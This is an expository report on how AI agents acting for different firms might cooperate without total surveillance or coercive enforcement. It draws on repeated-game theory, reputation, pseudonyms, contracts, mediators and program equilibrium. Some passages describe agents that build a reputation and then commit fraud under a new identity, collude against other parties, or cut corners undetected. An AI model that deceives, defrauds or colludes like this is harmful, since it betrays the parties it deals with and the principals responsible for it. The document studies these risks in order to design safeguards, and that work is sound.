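# Cooperation among AI agents without total surveillance or coercive enforcement

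## The question and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that plans and acts towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. Companies and private users run agents to write code, buy goods, answer customers and negotiate prices. As more companies and users do this, agents acting for different people meet in shared codebases, markets and online forums. It is an open question whether those agents can cooperate without anyone watching everything they do or forcing them to comply. Game theory, the study of human communities, computer security and law are all relevant to this question.

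A retailer's agent needs 10,000 product descriptions translated into Polish, and a translation company's agent offers to do the job overnight. Either the retailer pays first and risks getting poor work, or the translation company delivers first and risks not being paid. Each firm can read only its own agent's logs. If the translations are careless, the retailer cannot tell whether the translation company's agent cut corners, misread the order or handed the job to a third agent that has since shut down. The translation company cannot tell whether a complaint about quality is honest or an excuse not to pay.

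*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, calls this condition cross-organisational opacity. Each firm has its own logs, identity records and monitoring, which by default are not connected to those of other firms. The case goes only slightly beyond current practice. Agents from a company called Pactum already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within limits that Walmart sets, though people still negotiate for the suppliers.

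Thomas Hobbes described this difficulty in 1651, arguing that whoever performs first in a bargain "has no assurance the other will perform after" unless both fear some coercive power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* treats this passage as the basis of his case for the state. If Hobbes's argument also applies to AI agents, they mostly cannot cooperate without total surveillance or coercive enforcement.

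### Agents and principals

Reid and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it runs in a loop, planning a step, acting, observing the result and planning again. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. One principal may run a single agent or a swarm, which is many agents working at once with some shared means of communication.

The distinction between agent and principal matters because the gains and losses of a deal normally fall on the principal, such as the retailer, rather than on its agent. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that it is unclear what a model wants, or whether it would want money if it had a bank account. A penalty therefore has to either impose a loss on the principal, who then fixes or replaces the agent, or interfere with whatever goal the agent is pursuing.

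### How much anyone sees, and what makes agents comply

Monitoring is any process by which someone learns what an agent did. The amount of monitoring ranges from none to a full record of every message, draft and payment. Random checks fall in between, as when the retailer has a Polish speaker read 200 of the 10,000 descriptions. Monitoring can also happen after a delay, or cover a single fact. Selective disclosure means proving one fact, such as having enough money, without revealing the data behind it. One way to do this is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true. Another is secure hardware (also known as a trusted execution environment), a processor area that runs a program privately and certifies which program ran.

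Total surveillance is the most extreme form of monitoring, in which a party monitors everything all agents do and say and can use the information without their consent. A complete record of one deal is not total surveillance if both firms agreed to keep it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a design of this kind, in which every action is a signed entry in a record that all the parties hold and can check themselves.

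The second scale concerns what makes an agent, or its principal, keep to the bargain.

| Means | In the translation deal |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | The supplier does good work because it wants next month's order |
| Refusal to deal | The retailer takes its next order elsewhere |
| Loss of reputation | The retailer's complaint reaches other buyers |
| Forfeited deposit | The supplier loses money it put up before the job began |
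| Exclusion | The marketplace removes the supplier's agent |
| Force | A court seizes the supplier's money, or someone disables its agent without consent |

The rows depend on one another. For example, the supplier has an interest in next month's order only because the retailer is free to refuse it. A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps because doing so serves its own interest, and the possibility of refusal often creates that interest. A sanction is a penalty for breaking a rule, ranging from a lower rating to exclusion.

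Reputation is information about an agent's past conduct that reaches those who may deal with it later. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish it from trust, which they treat as a private threshold. An agent with a good public record can still fall short of a particular buyer's threshold for a risky job. They also note that an agent can inflate its record by accepting only easy work. A commitment device is anything that lets a party bind its own future action in a way that others can check, such as a deposit. ERC-8004, a protocol for registering agents on a blockchain, already uses both reputation and commitment devices. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), it matches the safeguard to the money at risk, using client ratings for small jobs and staked deposits, cryptographic proofs or secure hardware for large ones.

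People who design such systems often mix the two scales. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) reports Hu and Rong's list of six bases of trust between agents, which includes "proof" alongside "stake" and "reputation". Proof is about what others can observe, while a stake is something to lose. The difference matters in practice because a perfect record changes nothing if no one acts on it, and a large deposit is useless if no one can show that the supplier broke the deal.

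Hyland-Wood and colleagues distinguish deterrence, which punishes a bad action afterwards, from prevention, which blocks the action before it takes effect and so leaves nothing to punish. An escrow account that releases the retailer's money only when 10,000 files arrive is an example of prevention. It checks only that the files arrive, so it will still pay out for 10,000 bad translations. If both firms chose the escrow, it counts as a voluntary arrangement, however rigid it is.

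Coercion is harder to define. Here it means making an agent comply by force or by a threat it never agreed to. Refusing to deal with the agent, or applying a penalty it accepted in advance, doesn't count. *Coercion*, Kiener's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why philosophers have trouble drawing this line. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off, which has to be measured against a baseline. Robert Nozick offered two baselines, what would normally happen and what morality requires. A retailer that walks away from the translation company has threatened nothing by the moral baseline, because nobody owes the company an order. But if a customer of ten years threatens to leave, it is proposing to make the company worse off than it would normally expect to be, which is a threat by the other baseline.

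People also disagree about whether a legitimate threat can be coercive. On one view, only illegitimate threats are coercive, so an employer who says "do your job or I will fire you" is not coercing anyone. On the opposing view, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is plainly coercing someone, despite having every right to do so. The definition used here avoids this dispute by making prior agreement the test. A supplier that loses a deposit under terms it accepted has paid an agreed penalty, but it is coerced if the marketplace invents a fine afterwards and seizes funds to enforce it.

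Exclusion is hard to classify under that test. Removal from one of twenty competing marketplaces is little more than a refusal to deal, but a supplier with only one marketplace available hardly consents freely to its terms. John Stuart Mill thought that shutting people out of earning a living could be as effective as imprisoning them. It seems best to treat exclusion as non-coercive only where the excluded party has somewhere else to go.

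This report covers arrangements that stop short of both total surveillance and coercive enforcement. It excludes any arrangement in which one body records all agents, even if the worst penalty is a bad rating, and any that observes very little but enforces its rules by force. In practice, most commercial contracts can ultimately be taken to court. But courts are slow, and most interactions between agents will be over before a judge hears of them. Reid and colleagues also observe that once an agent has made a commitment across a firm's boundary on its principal's behalf, the principal cannot reverse it alone.

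### Who does the watching

A record's effect depends on who can read it. Four watchers come up repeatedly, and they differ in what they see and what they can do about it.

Peers are the other agents in a deal, together with their principals. They see the messages, files and payments that pass between the firms, and they can refuse the next deal and warn others. The platform is whoever operates the marketplace, code repository or forum. It sees the traffic of everyone who uses it and can suspend an account or hold a deposit. The principal sees its own agent's internal work, including drafts and reasoning that never reach the other side, and can correct, restrict or replace the agent.

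The state mostly gets involved after something has gone wrong. Investigators then need to establish which system acted and under whose authority. Identity and logging schemes would help them, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judges these schemes too new to assess. Among those who might monitor AI agents, the state is also the one that normally claims the right to use force.

These roles can combine. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a course text, describes a government that issues identifiers to agents while peers handle enforcement by avoiding any agent with no identifier or a bad history. Which watchers are present also depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, so principal and platform are the same body. Under federated governance, several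 organisations accept a common set of rules. Open environments have no central authority, and any order comes from standards that participants adopt voluntarily.

A principal's oversight of its own agent, even when complete, differs from surveillance of all agents by one body. The retailer may log every step its agent takes. It is responsible for that agent, and it learns about the translation company only what that company sent. If every principal did the same, each agent would be closely monitored, but no one would see what all the agents were doing. Rejecting total surveillance therefore does not limit a principal's oversight of its own agent. A company that hosts the models behind both agents is an awkward case. If it reads both sides' traffic, it is acting as a platform, regardless of how its contracts describe it.

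Oversight by principals does not solve the problem in the translation deal, though. Hyland-Wood and colleagues place controls in the model, around a single agent, or at the point where one agent's action takes effect on another. Whoever runs the agent owns the first two kinds of control and can switch them off, so the other party cannot rely on them.

### Two games

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to describe the temptation in the translation deal. Each side chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (careful work, prompt payment) or defect (careless work, a false complaint to avoid the bill). The retailer's payoff comes first in each cell.

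| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Retailer cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Retailer defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language-model agents, uses the same numbers and describes cooperating as giving up 1 so that the other player gains 2. If the supplier cooperates, the retailer gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the supplier defects, the retailer gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The retailer gets 1 more by defecting in either case, so game theorists call defection a strictly dominant action. The same holds for the supplier. If both defect for this reason, each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

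A situation like this, in which each party gains by not cooperating but all are worse off if none cooperates, is called a social dilemma. The table describes a single meeting. The continuation probability, written δ, is the chance that the same parties will interact for another round, and the theory of repeated interactions depends on it.

Many of the places where agents meet involve more than two parties. The public goods game covers these. Each of *n* players starts with 1 unit and chooses how much of it, *c*, to pay into a pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor α and shared equally, whoever paid in. Player *i* ends with

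1 − *cᵢ* + (α/*n*) × (the sum of all contributions).

The dilemma arises when α is more than 1 but less than *n*. Tewolde and colleagues use three players and α = 1.5, so each unit contributed creates 1.5 units for the group but returns only 0.5 to its contributor. If all three contribute, each ends with 1.5. If none does, each keeps 1. A lone free-rider, meaning a party that benefits from others' cooperation without contributing, ends with 2, while the two contributors end with 1 each. A lone contributor ends with 0.5. An open-source project that many firms' agents use and few maintain has roughly this structure.

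Uncooperative players are also harder to identify in the larger game. Once the retailer has checked the translations, it knows who let it down. A contributor that sees only the size of the pool knows that somebody held back, but with several other players it may not know who.

### How agents differ from people

Most of what we know about cooperation comes from studying people, and AI agents differ from people in several ways that are directly relevant to the two scales.

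Agents can be copied. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether that makes one agent or eighteen. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which picks out one agent as a lasting unit with coherent goals. Thin identity is enough to fine the principal, but a sanction meant to change the agent's own conduct requires thick identity, because penalizing the wrong copy deters nothing. Perrault and Wilder add that an agent may have no unique future self and may not particularly care about the reputation its continuations inherit.

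AI agents can also change identities easily. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes how an agent can build a good reputation, use it to commit one large fraud, and return under a new identity. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 humans, or about 88 agents per person. The ease of creating new identities weakens reputation and exclusion in particular. A forfeited deposit is less affected, because the owner loses the money whatever name they use next. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers putting a sanctioned operator's new agents on probation, which requires someone to be able to identify the operator.

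Agents can also act faster than people can check their work. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a trial in which agents competing for a shared job queue polled it 30 times a second. If a check takes a person an afternoon, an agent may have repeated a fault thousands of times before the person finds it.

Agents built on the same model tend to behave alike. Anthropic found that 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of code the same name, though it expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and run on different models. Because of this similarity, a single flaw can affect a whole population. Similarity may also make cooperation easier, since an agent can guess what its near-copy will do. This includes collusion, which is cooperation among some agents at the expense of others or against the rules they are under.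 A party that has another's source code can predict its behavior even better by running the code in advance. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, proved that this can improve the outcome for both sides where lack of trust in the simulated agent is the only obstacle, but that in some other games it leaves both worse off.

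## Theory of repeated dealings: how much must be observed

A common reason to keep a bargain is that the parties expect to deal again. This doesn't require firms to let a stranger run their agent's code in advance, which few will do. Suppose that after each translation job there is a probability δ of another, and that neither side knows which job will be the last. If both knew, each would cheat on the last job, which would remove the reason to behave well on the job before it, and so on back to the first. Suppose also that each agent follows the grim trigger rule, cooperating until either side defects and always defecting after that.

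With the payoffs given earlier, two agents that keep cooperating get 2 each per round. An agent that defects gets 3 once and then 1 in every later round, so it gains 1 now and loses 1 in each round that follows. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation therefore pays if

1 ≤ δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2.

In other words, the parties must expect at least one more deal on average. The threat is credible because, once the partnership has broken down, each side's best response to a defecting partner is to defect too. No court or marketplace has to step in, so the agreement is self-enforcing.

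This is the simplest case of what economists call the folk theorem. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The theorem states that if players are patient enough, almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure by itself can be an equilibrium of the repeated game.

### Missed defections and false alarms

The calculation assumed that each side always notices a defection. Suppose instead that the retailer's checks catch careless work only with probability q. The supplier still gains 1 by cutting corners, but it loses the later rounds only if the retailer notices. The condition becomes

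1 ≤ δq/(1 − δ), which means q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

| δ | Expected further deals | Defections the victim must notice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | every one |
| 0.8 | 4 | one in 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | one in 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | one in 99 |

A supplier that cuts corners on every job faces the same threshold, since each job brings a new risk of discovery. So partners with a reasonable prospect of further business can cooperate without total surveillance, even if they miss most defections. But this result depends heavily on the assumptions that the checks never raise a false alarm and that both sides know when the retailer discovers a defection.

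Suppose the reviewer sometimes objects to a translation that is correct but unusual, so that an alarm sounds in 5% of the rounds in which both agents cooperate. If δ = 0.9 and punishment is permanent, the total value V of the partnership satisfies

V = 2 + 0.9 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 10),

because a broken partnership pays 1 per round for an expected 10 rounds. V comes to about 16.9, or 1.69 per round instead of 2. False alarms have destroyed almost a third of the gain from cooperating.

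False alarms also weaken deterrence, since an honest agent can expect less from future dealings and may be punished anyway. If f is the false-alarm rate, the condition becomes q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + 2f. At δ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the retailer has to notice 21% of defections, up from 11% without false alarms. An alarm must also be more than twice as likely after a defection as after honest work, or no amount of patience will deter defection. Forgiveness recovers some of the loss. If the retailer notices half of all defections, four rounds of mutual defection before cooperation resumes are enough to deter cheating, and the average payoff rises to about 1.87.

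Green and Porter (1984) modeled cartels that face this problem. Firms that see only the market price cannot tell a rival's secret overproduction from weak demand, so they respond to a low price with a temporary price war. Price wars happen in the model even though nobody has cheated, because every member would have a reason to cheat if the cartel ignored low prices.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) showed that patient players can often avoid most of this waste. Their theorem applies when signals are public, so that everyone sees them, and informative enough to distinguish one player's deviation from another's. The players can then punish the likely culprit by shifting value to the other side, instead of ending cooperation for both. In the translation deal, the supplier might owe a discount on its next job.

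That theorem holds the quality of the signals fixed and lets δ approach 1. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, worked out how patience and monitoring trade off against each other. They proved that in any equilibrium with noisy signals,

gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

Payoff variance is how much a player's payoff varies during play. Detectability measures how far a deviation shifts the odds of what others observe. For a single alarm that sounds with probability q after a deviation and f otherwise, detectability is (q − f)²/(f(1 − f)). If f stays fixed, halving the gap between q and f cuts detectability to a quarter, and the parties then need about four times as many expected future deals to compensate.

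The bound still applies if a neutral mediator collects every signal and advises each player what to do. Giving all existing observations to one central body may help agents coordinate, but only better observations or more patient agents can raise the bound.

AI agents deal much faster than people, which brings δ closer to 1, but this hardly makes cooperation easier to sustain if checking stays at human speed. If the retailer splits one daily order into 100 small ones, the chance of a further order rises from 0.9 to about 0.999, and the retailer needs to notice only one defection in 950. But a reviewer who reads the same number of descriptions per day is now 100 times less likely to check any given order, so the chance of a check falls from one in nine to one in 900, and the retailer gains almost nothing. Sugaya and Wolitzky's general result has the same implication, because it measures patience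 relative to the rate at which information arrives rather than to calendar time.

### When each side sees something different

In practice each firm sees only its own side of the deal, which theorists call private monitoring. If the retailer is confident that the supplier always does careful work, it must regard a bad review as a mistake, and it has no reason to end a profitable relationship over it. But if the retailer never acts on bad reviews, the supplier has no reason to be careful. If the retailer does withhold payment, the supplier can't tell whether this is punishment or cheating, and may retaliate.

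One solution is for agents to defect occasionally at random, so that a bad review is informative. But a player will randomize only if its options are equally good, which usually depends on the exact value of δ. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) requires strategies to stay optimal across a range of high δ, which seems fair when nobody knows δ precisely. Many cooperative outcomes meet this requirement under perfect monitoring, but cooperation fails in the prisoner's dilemma when private signals are independent given the players' actions.

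Talking is a more practical solution. In Compte (1998) and Kandori and Matsushima (1998), players publicly announce what they have observed, and rewards and punishments depend on those announcements. The difficulty is honesty, because a retailer that gets a discount whenever it reports bad work will report bad work even when the work is good. These schemes therefore make a player's own payoff independent of what it reports, so a fine for bad translations must not go to the retailer that complained. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, describe such communication as essentially a way to make monitoring more precise. They also cite later work in which players with poor enough monitoring cannot cooperate without communication.

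### Strangers and large groups

Many agents will meet only once. Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994) showed that a community of strangers can cooperate even when each member knows only what happened in its own meetings. An agent that meets a defector starts defecting against its later partners, who do the same to theirs, until cooperation has collapsed everywhere and the first defector eventually suffers too. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) extended the idea to almost any game, without records or communication.

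Taken at face value, these theorems imply that agents need hardly any monitoring beyond their own experience, because the threat of general collapse is enough to keep them cooperating. But this threat is very fragile. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, point out that Ellison's result depends on mistakes being rare even relative to the size of the group. They report that the value of cooperation falls to zero in a group large enough for somebody to make a mistake in most rounds.

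A few permanently uncooperative members are just as damaging. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, allowed for some players who always take the same action. They proved that if the uncertainty about how many there are is spread smoothly enough, almost everyone in a large anonymous group defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Roughly, an agent that turns to permanent defection makes the group look as if it had one more bad member, and since nobody knew the number to begin with, the others hardly react.

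*Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (2020), an earlier draft by Sugaya and Wolitzky, shows that even when players are identifiable, cooperation is impossible in a group of N players if (1 − δ)√N is very large. A marketplace 100 times bigger therefore needs a 1 − δ ten times smaller to stay equally clear of that limit. Splitting into smaller groups can help, but it reduces trade somewhat.

*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys this literature and reaches the opposite of the early conclusion. Once a model includes a little uncertainty about who is cooperative, communities need to sanction individuals, which takes a lot of information and communication. The kind of information also matters. If a record shows only that a retailer withheld payment, a retailer that refused to pay a cheat looks like a cheat itself. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark,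 Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2022) studies records of this sort and finds that much more cooperation is possible when an entry can reflect what both parties did.

The need for individual sanctions also arises when all agents see the same public signal. Suppose 1,000 agents share one alarm that sounds if any of them defects. If no agent ever defects by accident, the alarm is enough, because any deliberate defection triggers it. If each agent defects by accident 1% of the time, the alarm stays silent in only about one round in 23,000, so a deliberate defection has almost no effect on whether it sounds. A contributor to the public goods game who sees only the size of the pool has a similar problem.

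Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, proved that with independent slips of this kind, the information needed for cooperation grows in proportion to the number of players. Collective punishments, such as price wars, work only if the players are exponentially patient relative to the size of the group, but random audits of individuals come close to the best possible use of limited information. At δ = 0.9, auditing one deal in nine for each of 1,000 agents means about 111 checks per round. The audited share of each agent's conduct barely has to rise as the group grows.

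Some forms of privacy, however, conflict directly with the observation that cooperation requires. Differential privacy is a formal guarantee that one individual's conduct has very little effect on the odds of what others observe. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014) proved in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that, for a fixed δ, sufficiently private signals leave only equilibria close to those of a single meeting. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means defection. A marketplace that published only totals with added noise would protect every agent's privacy but remove the deterrent to defection. Random audits avoid this problem by revealing a few agents' conduct in full and leaving the rest private.

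### When less information, or later information, helps

Kandori (1992) proved that better public signals never hurt players who base their actions only on public information, because they can agree to ignore the extra detail. The argument fails for private information, because nobody can make a player ignore what it knows.

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) found that delaying information can also make cooperation more efficient. Suppose the retailer checks every job but reveals the results in batches, and punishes the supplier only if every result in a batch is bad. An honest supplier almost never fails such a test. If the supplier learned each result immediately, it could work carelessly for the rest of the batch after a single good result without being punished. Because it doesn't learn the results until the batch ends, it has to keep working carefully.

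With a 5% false-alarm rate and half of all defections noticed, mutual punishment after single checks lowers the partners' payoffs by at least 0.11 per round. Judging jobs in pairs reduces the loss to about 0.06, but punishment becomes so unlikely that it deters only very patient partners, with a δ of about 0.98 or higher.

Evidence from cartels suggests that hiding information can also help harmful cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the isostatic graphite cartel, whose members passed around a calculator and secretly entered their sales, so that each could see only the total. Members of the plasterboard cartel sent their figures to an industry group, which returned only aggregates. Competition authorities had long assumed that cartels want members to see each other's prices and sales so that they can catch cheats.

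This is because a firm can also use detailed information to decide when and where to cheat. In the model, each firm keeps to its home market. A firm easily notices when a rival enters that market, so it needs no data about foreign markets to enforce the deal. But it could use such data to learn when demand abroad is high enough to make entering those markets worthwhile. The result depends on this arrangement. The authors call their statistical evidence for the pattern weak, though they also have several documented cases.

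*The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, studies a bidding ring that, when it feared defection, hid the winning bid from the members assigned to lose. A member who wanted to undercut the winner then had to guess that bid, and might break the agreement and still lose the auction. The published version (2026) estimates, by fitting a model to the ring's bids, that randomizing the secret bid may have raised the firms' profits by about 56%.

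The legal consequence, according to MIT News, is that sharing little data with rivals does not show that a firm didn't collude. The same should hold for agents that sell in one marketplace, so limiting what they can see of each other may not prevent collusion. Tools for selective disclosure could serve the same purpose as the cartel's calculator.

### New names and missing selves

Every form of reputation discussed so far assumes that a cheat cannot return under a new name. Friedman and Resnick dropped that assumption. Their players meet at random, see the full public history of each other's current name, and can take a new name at no cost. Each payoff is the one used here minus 1, and the fixed share of players who leave every round plays the role of 1 − δ.

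When players have permanent names, they can sustain cooperation by defecting against anyone who misbehaved in the previous round. This fails when players can rename themselves freely, because a cheat can return as a newcomer whom everyone trusts. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any defection, but then a single slip would end cooperation for everyone. They can solve the problem by imposing dues on newcomers, who must cooperate with established players even though those players sometimes defect against them. This makes cheating unattractive because a cheat who returned under a new name would face the dues again.

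At δ = 0.9, in a large group where slips are rare, established players have to exploit newcomers in about 58% of their meetings, and the average payoff drops from 2 to about 1.95. The loss roughly doubles if players leave twice as fast. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does substantially better in a large population with occasional mistakes. Honest newcomers therefore lose out even when hardly anyone cheats, because players can easily take new names.

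An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat would shut out poor honest players. The paper instead recommends a name that each person can obtain only once per marketplace. An intermediary certifies the name without seeing it, much as someone might sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Other players know that the holder cannot replace the name, but not who the holder is. Ford and Strauss similarly argue that accountability usually fails because identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. They propose giving each person one online persona at physical gatherings. Because AI agents can be copied, both schemes would have to attach the name to a principal.

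Established agents pose a different risk. In *Tempting the Agent*, an agent's reputation determines how much money clients entrust to it, so a better reputation gives the agent more future fees to lose but also more money to steal today. When reputation changes slowly and an agent that cheats must start again from scratch, a larger reputation makes cheating more tempting if the share of entrusted money the agent can take exceeds its fee rate times 1/(1 − δ).

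Suppose an agent can steal 70% of what it handles and earns a 6% fee. At δ = 0.9, its future fees are worth 60% of the current volume, less than it could steal, so its temptation to steal grows with its reputation. A client may then be wrong to trust it more because of its long record. At δ = 0.95, the future fees are worth 120% of the current volume, and a good reputation restrains the agent.

A lasting name doesn't guarantee consistent behaviour either, because an operator can keep an agent's well-rated name while switching to a cheaper model. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that classical reputation systems such as EigenTrust, which was designed for file-sharing networks, don't directly address the replacement of an agent's code or changes in its behaviour.

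Reputation is also a weaker incentive if an agent cares little about its own continuations, a possibility that Perrault and Wilder raised. If w, from 0 to 1, is how much the agent values its successors' payoffs relative to its own, the earlier condition for cooperation becomes wq ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.9, an agent that cares half as much about its successors as about itself must expect others to notice at least two in nine of its defections, rather than one in nine. If w is below one ninth, even perfect monitoring isn't enough to sustain cooperation.

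This matters less where the loss falls on a principal that can replace the agent. That seems to be the case for most commercial agents today, if the agent pursues its principal's interests and the principal learns of bad conduct. It isn't the case for an agent that has no principal or whose principal nobody can trace. Similar agents might still cooperate without concern for reputation, though Perrault and Wilder note that whether an agent should cooperate with its copies depends on which decision theory it follows.

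### Many equilibria and imperfect reasoners

The folk theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not show that it will happen. Permanent defection is an equilibrium at every value of δ. If the partners are patient enough, there is also an equilibrium in which the supplier always works carefully while the retailer cheats on just under half of its payments. The supplier then averages slightly more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, and the retailer averages nearly 2.5. The mathematics does not determine which of these outcomes two agents will reach when they first meet. A shared convention or a few messages might settle it, depending on the agents.

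The theorems also assume that players work out their best strategy and expect everyone else to do the same. A language model may misjudge δ, lose track of earlier rounds, or accept a bad excuse for late payment. It may also cooperate in a single meeting, where the theory predicts defection, because of habits from training. So real agents could cooperate more or less than the formulas imply, and one has to observe them to find out which.

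## Theory of voluntary binding agreements and disclosure

Two firms that will deal only once have no future business to lose, so in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by defecting. They can still cooperate if they bind themselves before the deal begins. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces this idea to Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by committing irrevocably to a conditional choice. Theorists have since studied several ways to make such commitments, including contracts, mediators and programs that read each other's code.

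### Contracts

Suppose the retailer and the translation company agree that if one of them defects while the other cooperates, the defector pays the other 2. The payoffs become:

| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Retailer cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Retailer defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

The retailer now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the supplier does. The same holds for the supplier, so cooperation is strictly dominant for both firms, and neither has to trust the other or predict its behaviour. Any payment above 1 would have this effect.

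Someone still has to establish who defected. Suppose an arbiter detects a defection with probability q, wrongly finds one after honest work with probability f, and makes each firm found at fault pay the other t. Cooperation is then dominant if t(q − f) > 1. If the arbiter detects half of all defections and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, t must be more than about 2.2. This condition doesn't depend on the continuation probability δ. False alarms also waste little, because the money passes to the other firm. But if the arbiter detects only one defection in 50, the payment has to exceed 50 even without false alarms, and few suppliers could put up that much for a job worth 2.

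Both parties also have to accept the contract. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by Jackson and Wilkie (2005) that side payments that each player can promise on its own will not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. One difficulty is that a player can use such a promise as a bribe. If a lone defector earned 4 instead of 3, the supplier could offer the retailer slightly more than 1 to cooperate while the supplier defects. The retailer would accept, since it would otherwise get 1, and the supplier would keep almost 3. Requiring both signatures prevents this but also lets either firm block the contract. Tewolde and colleagues note that both firms rejecting the contract and defecting remains an equilibrium, because a firm gains nothing by signing alone.

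The parties must also agree on the size of the payment. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, a player can raise another's payoff by 10 by giving up 1 of its own, and a promised payment of 5 makes this worthwhile. Any other payment between 1 and 10 would also work, but the payer prefers a smaller one and the recipient a larger one.

### Mediators

A mediator plays on behalf of players who ask it to. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define it as a reliable entity that behaves in a prespecified way but cannot enforce behaviour, because players can still act for themselves. For example, a mediator could announce that it will cooperate for both firms if both delegate to it, and defect for a firm that delegates alone.

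| | Supplier delegates | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retailer delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Retailer cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Retailer defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the supplier delegates, the retailer's best response is to delegate too, so mutual delegation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but a weaker one than before, because delegating never does worse than defecting and does better if the other firm also delegates.

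Mediators can also deter players from leaving as a group. In the three-player public goods game described earlier, suppose the mediator contributes for everyone if all three players delegate, and contributes nothing otherwise. Two players who leave together share a total of 2 however they play, compared with 3 if they stay. However, one faulty agent that fails to delegate ends cooperation for everyone. If the mediator instead kept contributing for the other two, the player who left would earn 2 instead of 1.5, so everyone would want to leave.

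A mediator doesn't need the power to punish or a record of past conduct. But every party has to trust it to follow its announced rule, and the mediator has to be able to take the relevant action itself. For example, it can release a payment or choose a delivery route, but it can't ensure that a translation is done carefully unless it runs the translation company's agent, which the company may not allow.

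### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) proposes a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both firms submit it, each gets 2. If one firm submits a different program, the other firm's program defects, and the first firm gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even if the firms meet only once and have no court or mediator.

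The exact-copy rule is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a stray comment in one program's code is enough to make both programs defect. Firms that write their programs separately would almost never produce identical text. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques."

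Their alternative, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a formal system can prove "if statement S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself. Let S be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate. If S had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. The system can prove this from the programs' code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

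The same reasoning works for FairBots written in different programming languages. It also shows why the programs must look for proof of cooperation. A program that defects whenever it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates, defects against a copy of itself.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its formal system proves only true statements. But it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though defecting would give it a better outcome. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. No program can be best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one.

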